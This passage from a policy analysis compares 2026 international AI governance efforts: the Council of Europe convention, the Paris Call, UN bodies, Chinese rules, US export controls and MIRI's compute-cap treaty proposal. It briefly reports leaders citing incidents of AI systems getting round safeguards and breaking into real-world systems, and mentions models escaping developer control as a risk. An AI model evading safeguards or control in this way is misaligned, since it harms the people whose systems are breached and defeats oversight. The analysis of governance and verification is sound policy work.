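| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | 40 experts, and all UN member states | Assess the evidence each year and meet to discuss it | None | None |
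| Paris Call (2026) | Nine governments and nine companies | Build common evaluations, share alerts, keep the means to shut models down | None | Outside checking, by promise |

The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty among them, and it is not yet in force. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from the organisation's member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that only the EU, which is not a member state, had ratified it by late October. At least four more ratifications are therefore needed.

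Joining may also change little for frontier developers. The convention lets each party decide how to deal with private companies, and the EU declared that it would use the AI Act, which already binds them. Parties need not apply the convention to national security activities. The convention's most demanding clause requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or ban, but a government can make that assessment and conclude that none is needed.

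The G7's framework is less demanding. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, began collecting companies' answers to questions drawn from a G7 code of conduct. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI answered in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't audit them.

The network of institutes has the most technical skill, but it has no authority of its own and no right to demand a model from anyone. In late 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had already done with their own names.

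The UN bodies have the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. It appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel may describe the evidence but not prescribe policy. In June it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

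On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but dropped the Japanese company Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the American Treasury secretary took part in the talks, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

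Parts of the text are surprisingly strong. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". None of the three American state laws lets officials stop training or internal use. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. But developers have to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices, so a company that now allows little outside testing could say that it complies. The text has no deadlines, penalties or common risk limits, so the French safety group CeSIA's criticism that it lacks teeth seems fair.

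Leaders have called for more international control of frontier AI than they have agreed to. In September 2026, 21 countries and the European Commission backed an appeal for mandatory testing before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Neither the United States nor China was on Finland's list of signatories.

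At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, and to be more open about near misses as well as serious incidents (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Openness about near misses would fill a gap in the American state laws. The next day he told the Security Council that his proposal meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres cannot impose the deadline, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to press for it.

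The Barbados summit also showed that poorer countries may see the problem differently. Participants wanted frontier models under human control, but they also asked for shared regional pools of AI chips and more investment. Chatham House thinks that middle powers have become less keen on strict rules because they worry about access to the technology. More of them might accept common limits if a framework offered computing power and testing skills in return.

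### China's rules at home and position abroad

Since August 2023, China has generally required a company to pass a security assessment and register its model before offering a chatbot to the mainland public. Officials have registered hundreds of models this way, which is some evidence that licensing at scale is practical. The assessment deals largely with what a model says, above all about politics, and much less with whether it could escape control or help build a weapon. The rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the mainland public, so they do not cover training or in-house use.

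The Chinese government prefers the UN to groups of rich democracies. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. According to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), China is also one of more than 20 countries that have nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI skills and capacity. But helping other countries use AI does not restrict Chinese developers. Chatham House also doubts that China could accept inspections that gave outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes.

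The two leading powers have managed one narrow agreement. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement imposed no burden on either country's AI companies, which probably helps explain why it was possible.

### How the June order affected America's allies

Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June 2026, after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it days later because of the export order. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that governments tried to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme at the G7, under which only certain countries would get the most advanced capabilities. It argues that shutting out foreign AI institutes and cyber defenders weakened the shared evidence and trust that countries would need in a crisis.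 It adds that restricting a model just before release does not slow frontier development.

National security controls can lead allies to cooperate. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, the Netherlands and Japan adopted controls in 2023 on the machines that make advanced chips. Companies in those two countries make tools that are very hard to replace, so their controls closed a large gap in the American restrictions. They also gave China a stronger reason to pay for a chip industry of its own.

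Controls can also drive customers to other suppliers. From 1999 the United States regulated commercial satellites as munitions. European manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American export rules. Congress loosened the controls more than a decade later.

The June 2026 order looks more like the satellite case than the chip talks. In the chip talks, allied governments had something Washington needed and shared at least some of its worry about China. The June order treated a French hospital the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. Some countries already prefer Chinese open models, which American officials cannot switch off. At the UN in September, Macron said that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and the capacity to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors" (Global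 Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). He had wanted European AI long before June, but the order gave him a good example of the dependence he was warning about.

The order's effect on behaviour is hard to judge because it lasted only 18 days and no published figures seem to show customers leaving over it. A longer ban would give foreign buyers more reason to switch. If they switched to developers outside any safety regime, a control meant to limit dangerous models could leave a smaller share of the world's AI under any limits.

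### Stronger institutions or a treaty between the major powers

Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Global AI governance* for building on existing institutions. They think a powerful new AI institution is unrealistic because of rivalry between states, badly functioning international bodies and disagreement about priorities. They would instead strengthen the "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge, by giving these bodies more capacity and coordinating them better. Progress in one body could then help progress in another.

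Later proposals make this approach more specific. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, suggests using the UN Dialogue to produce a common evaluation framework for frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* goes further, arguing that incompatible national rules are not a failure. However, it is about how banks, hospitals and cities adopt AI. A hospital can follow local rules without affecting the neighbouring country, but a model that escapes its developer's control may not stay in one jurisdiction.

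Having several institutions also has a political advantage. Schiff, drawing on earlier work by Cihon and colleagues, notes that decentralised bodies may be harder to capture and less likely to fail all at once, while a central body would be cheaper and better at coordinating. An industry that can block one treaty might struggle to block ten smaller processes. But it can afford to send experts to all ten, which few campaign groups can, and it can choose whichever forum has the weakest requirements.

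The opposing view is that none of this will stop dangerous development in time. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's advanced H100 AI chips would have to let it be monitored.

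The chip rule supports the cap, because a cluster small enough to stay hidden could not easily break it. At 40% of their peak speed for ordinary training, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. The cap is far stricter than anything in force. It is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties, and GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 21 times as much computation to train as the cap would allow. Every leading developer would have to stop training new frontier models.

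One intermediate position came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems to evaluate and verify frontier capabilities. He made the proposal at the Security Council in September 2026 (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). It would require much less of Anthropic than MIRI's draft would, but it would still need some of the same inspectors.

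### Speed, coverage and verification

The existing institutions are slow. UN members agreed in September 2024 to set up the panel and the Dialogue, and the Dialogue first met 22 months later. If the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, they would grow about 19 times larger in that time. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls that September but argued that the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions. The Paris Call came together faster, probably because it sets no binding deadlines.

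Major powers can conclude a treaty quickly once they want one. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to settle the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it was in force by October. But years of failed talks had come first, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides the previous autumn. MIRI concedes in its report that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist. In a speech to the UN in September, President Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times reported. A direct deal with China might not count as such a scheme, and Chatham House says his administration prefers bilateral partnerships. But nothing he has said suggests that he would accept a cap on American training.

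The speed objection is right that institutions move slowly, but that doesn't by itself favour a treaty, because a treaty negotiated in two weeks after a ten-year wait is also slow. Chatham House's report suggests that lasting rules may come only after a crisis, when inaction becomes worse than coordination. If so, the useful question for both sides is what governments would have ready when that crisis comes.

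A US–China treaty would reach most of the leading developers, whereas neither country takes full part in the existing agreements. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention under President Biden but has not ratified it, opposed the UN panel and stayed out of the Paris Call. Of the five instruments in the table, China takes part only in the UN bodies. Because a handful of firms make the most advanced chips and the machines used to produce them, the two governments could also put pressure on countries that stayed out of the treaty. Some countries might still carry on outside it, as France and China did after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Neither joined, and France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty also would not reach open weights already in circulation.

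Verification is the hardest of the three tests for both sides. None of the five instruments provides for inspectors. MIRI's draft relies mainly on counting chips and checking how their owners use them. Counting has an advantage in dealing with China because inspectors can do it without seeing a model's weights. Telling whether a large cluster is training a new model or only running an existing one requires closer access, and much of the technology for doing this discreetly is still immature.

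A cap on computation would also drift. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a developer could have matched GPT-4 within MIRI's cap by about the end of 2025. The draft therefore allows for changes to the thresholds and also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training. Three researchers working on a better algorithm would be easier to hide than a data centre, which is large and uses a lot of power. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty faced a similar problem with underground tests, and left them out because they could not agree on inspections.

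### Preparing for a treaty or replacing it

Supporters of gradual measures can reply that a treaty needs definitions, inspectors and legal powers, which somebody has to create first. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, for example, and it was inspecting civilian reactors well before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made its inspections compulsory for most countries. Without the agency, the treaty's drafters would have had to set up an inspectorate as well as write the commitments.

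National AI rules are producing some of what a treaty would need. Statutes define training computation, the EU can demand a developer's real figures, and the institutes employ people who know how to test a dangerous model. But these are better preparation for a treaty on releases than for one on training. A cap on training like MIRI's would depend on registering chips and letting inspectors into data centres to see what the chips are doing, and none of the four reporting laws provides for either. Governments that wanted to keep the option of a cap open could start with a national register of large chip clusters, which they could set up without an international agreement.

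Preparation can also go unused. In 1976 an international group of scientists began working out how to detect nuclear tests with a shared network of seismic stations. Their methods were largely ready by the time diplomats finished the comprehensive test ban treaty in 1996, but the treaty is still not in force.

Small agreements may weaken demand for large ones. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and protest faded, but the United States carried out more than half of all its nuclear tests after the treaty, underground. A well-publicised AI declaration could have a similar effect if it eased public worry without limiting training. Treaty advocates face this risk too, because the first treaty that the United States and China could both sign would probably be partial.

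So far the AI record is mixed. After the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023, governments turned the series towards investment and adoption, and the hosts renamed it the AI Action Summit in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in 2026. Early declarations did not build steadily into stronger ones. The demands of autumn 2026 followed a summer of serious incidents, and in their September appeal the leaders mentioned AI systems that had got round safeguards and broken into real-world systems. The earlier work still helped, since the Paris Call names the Seoul commitments and the institutes' network as foundations.

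Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, unlike the group that signed in Paris. If the two countries agreed there on even a common incident report or a shared test for biological weapons risk, that would be better evidence that national measures can add up than another declaration from countries that build few frontier models.
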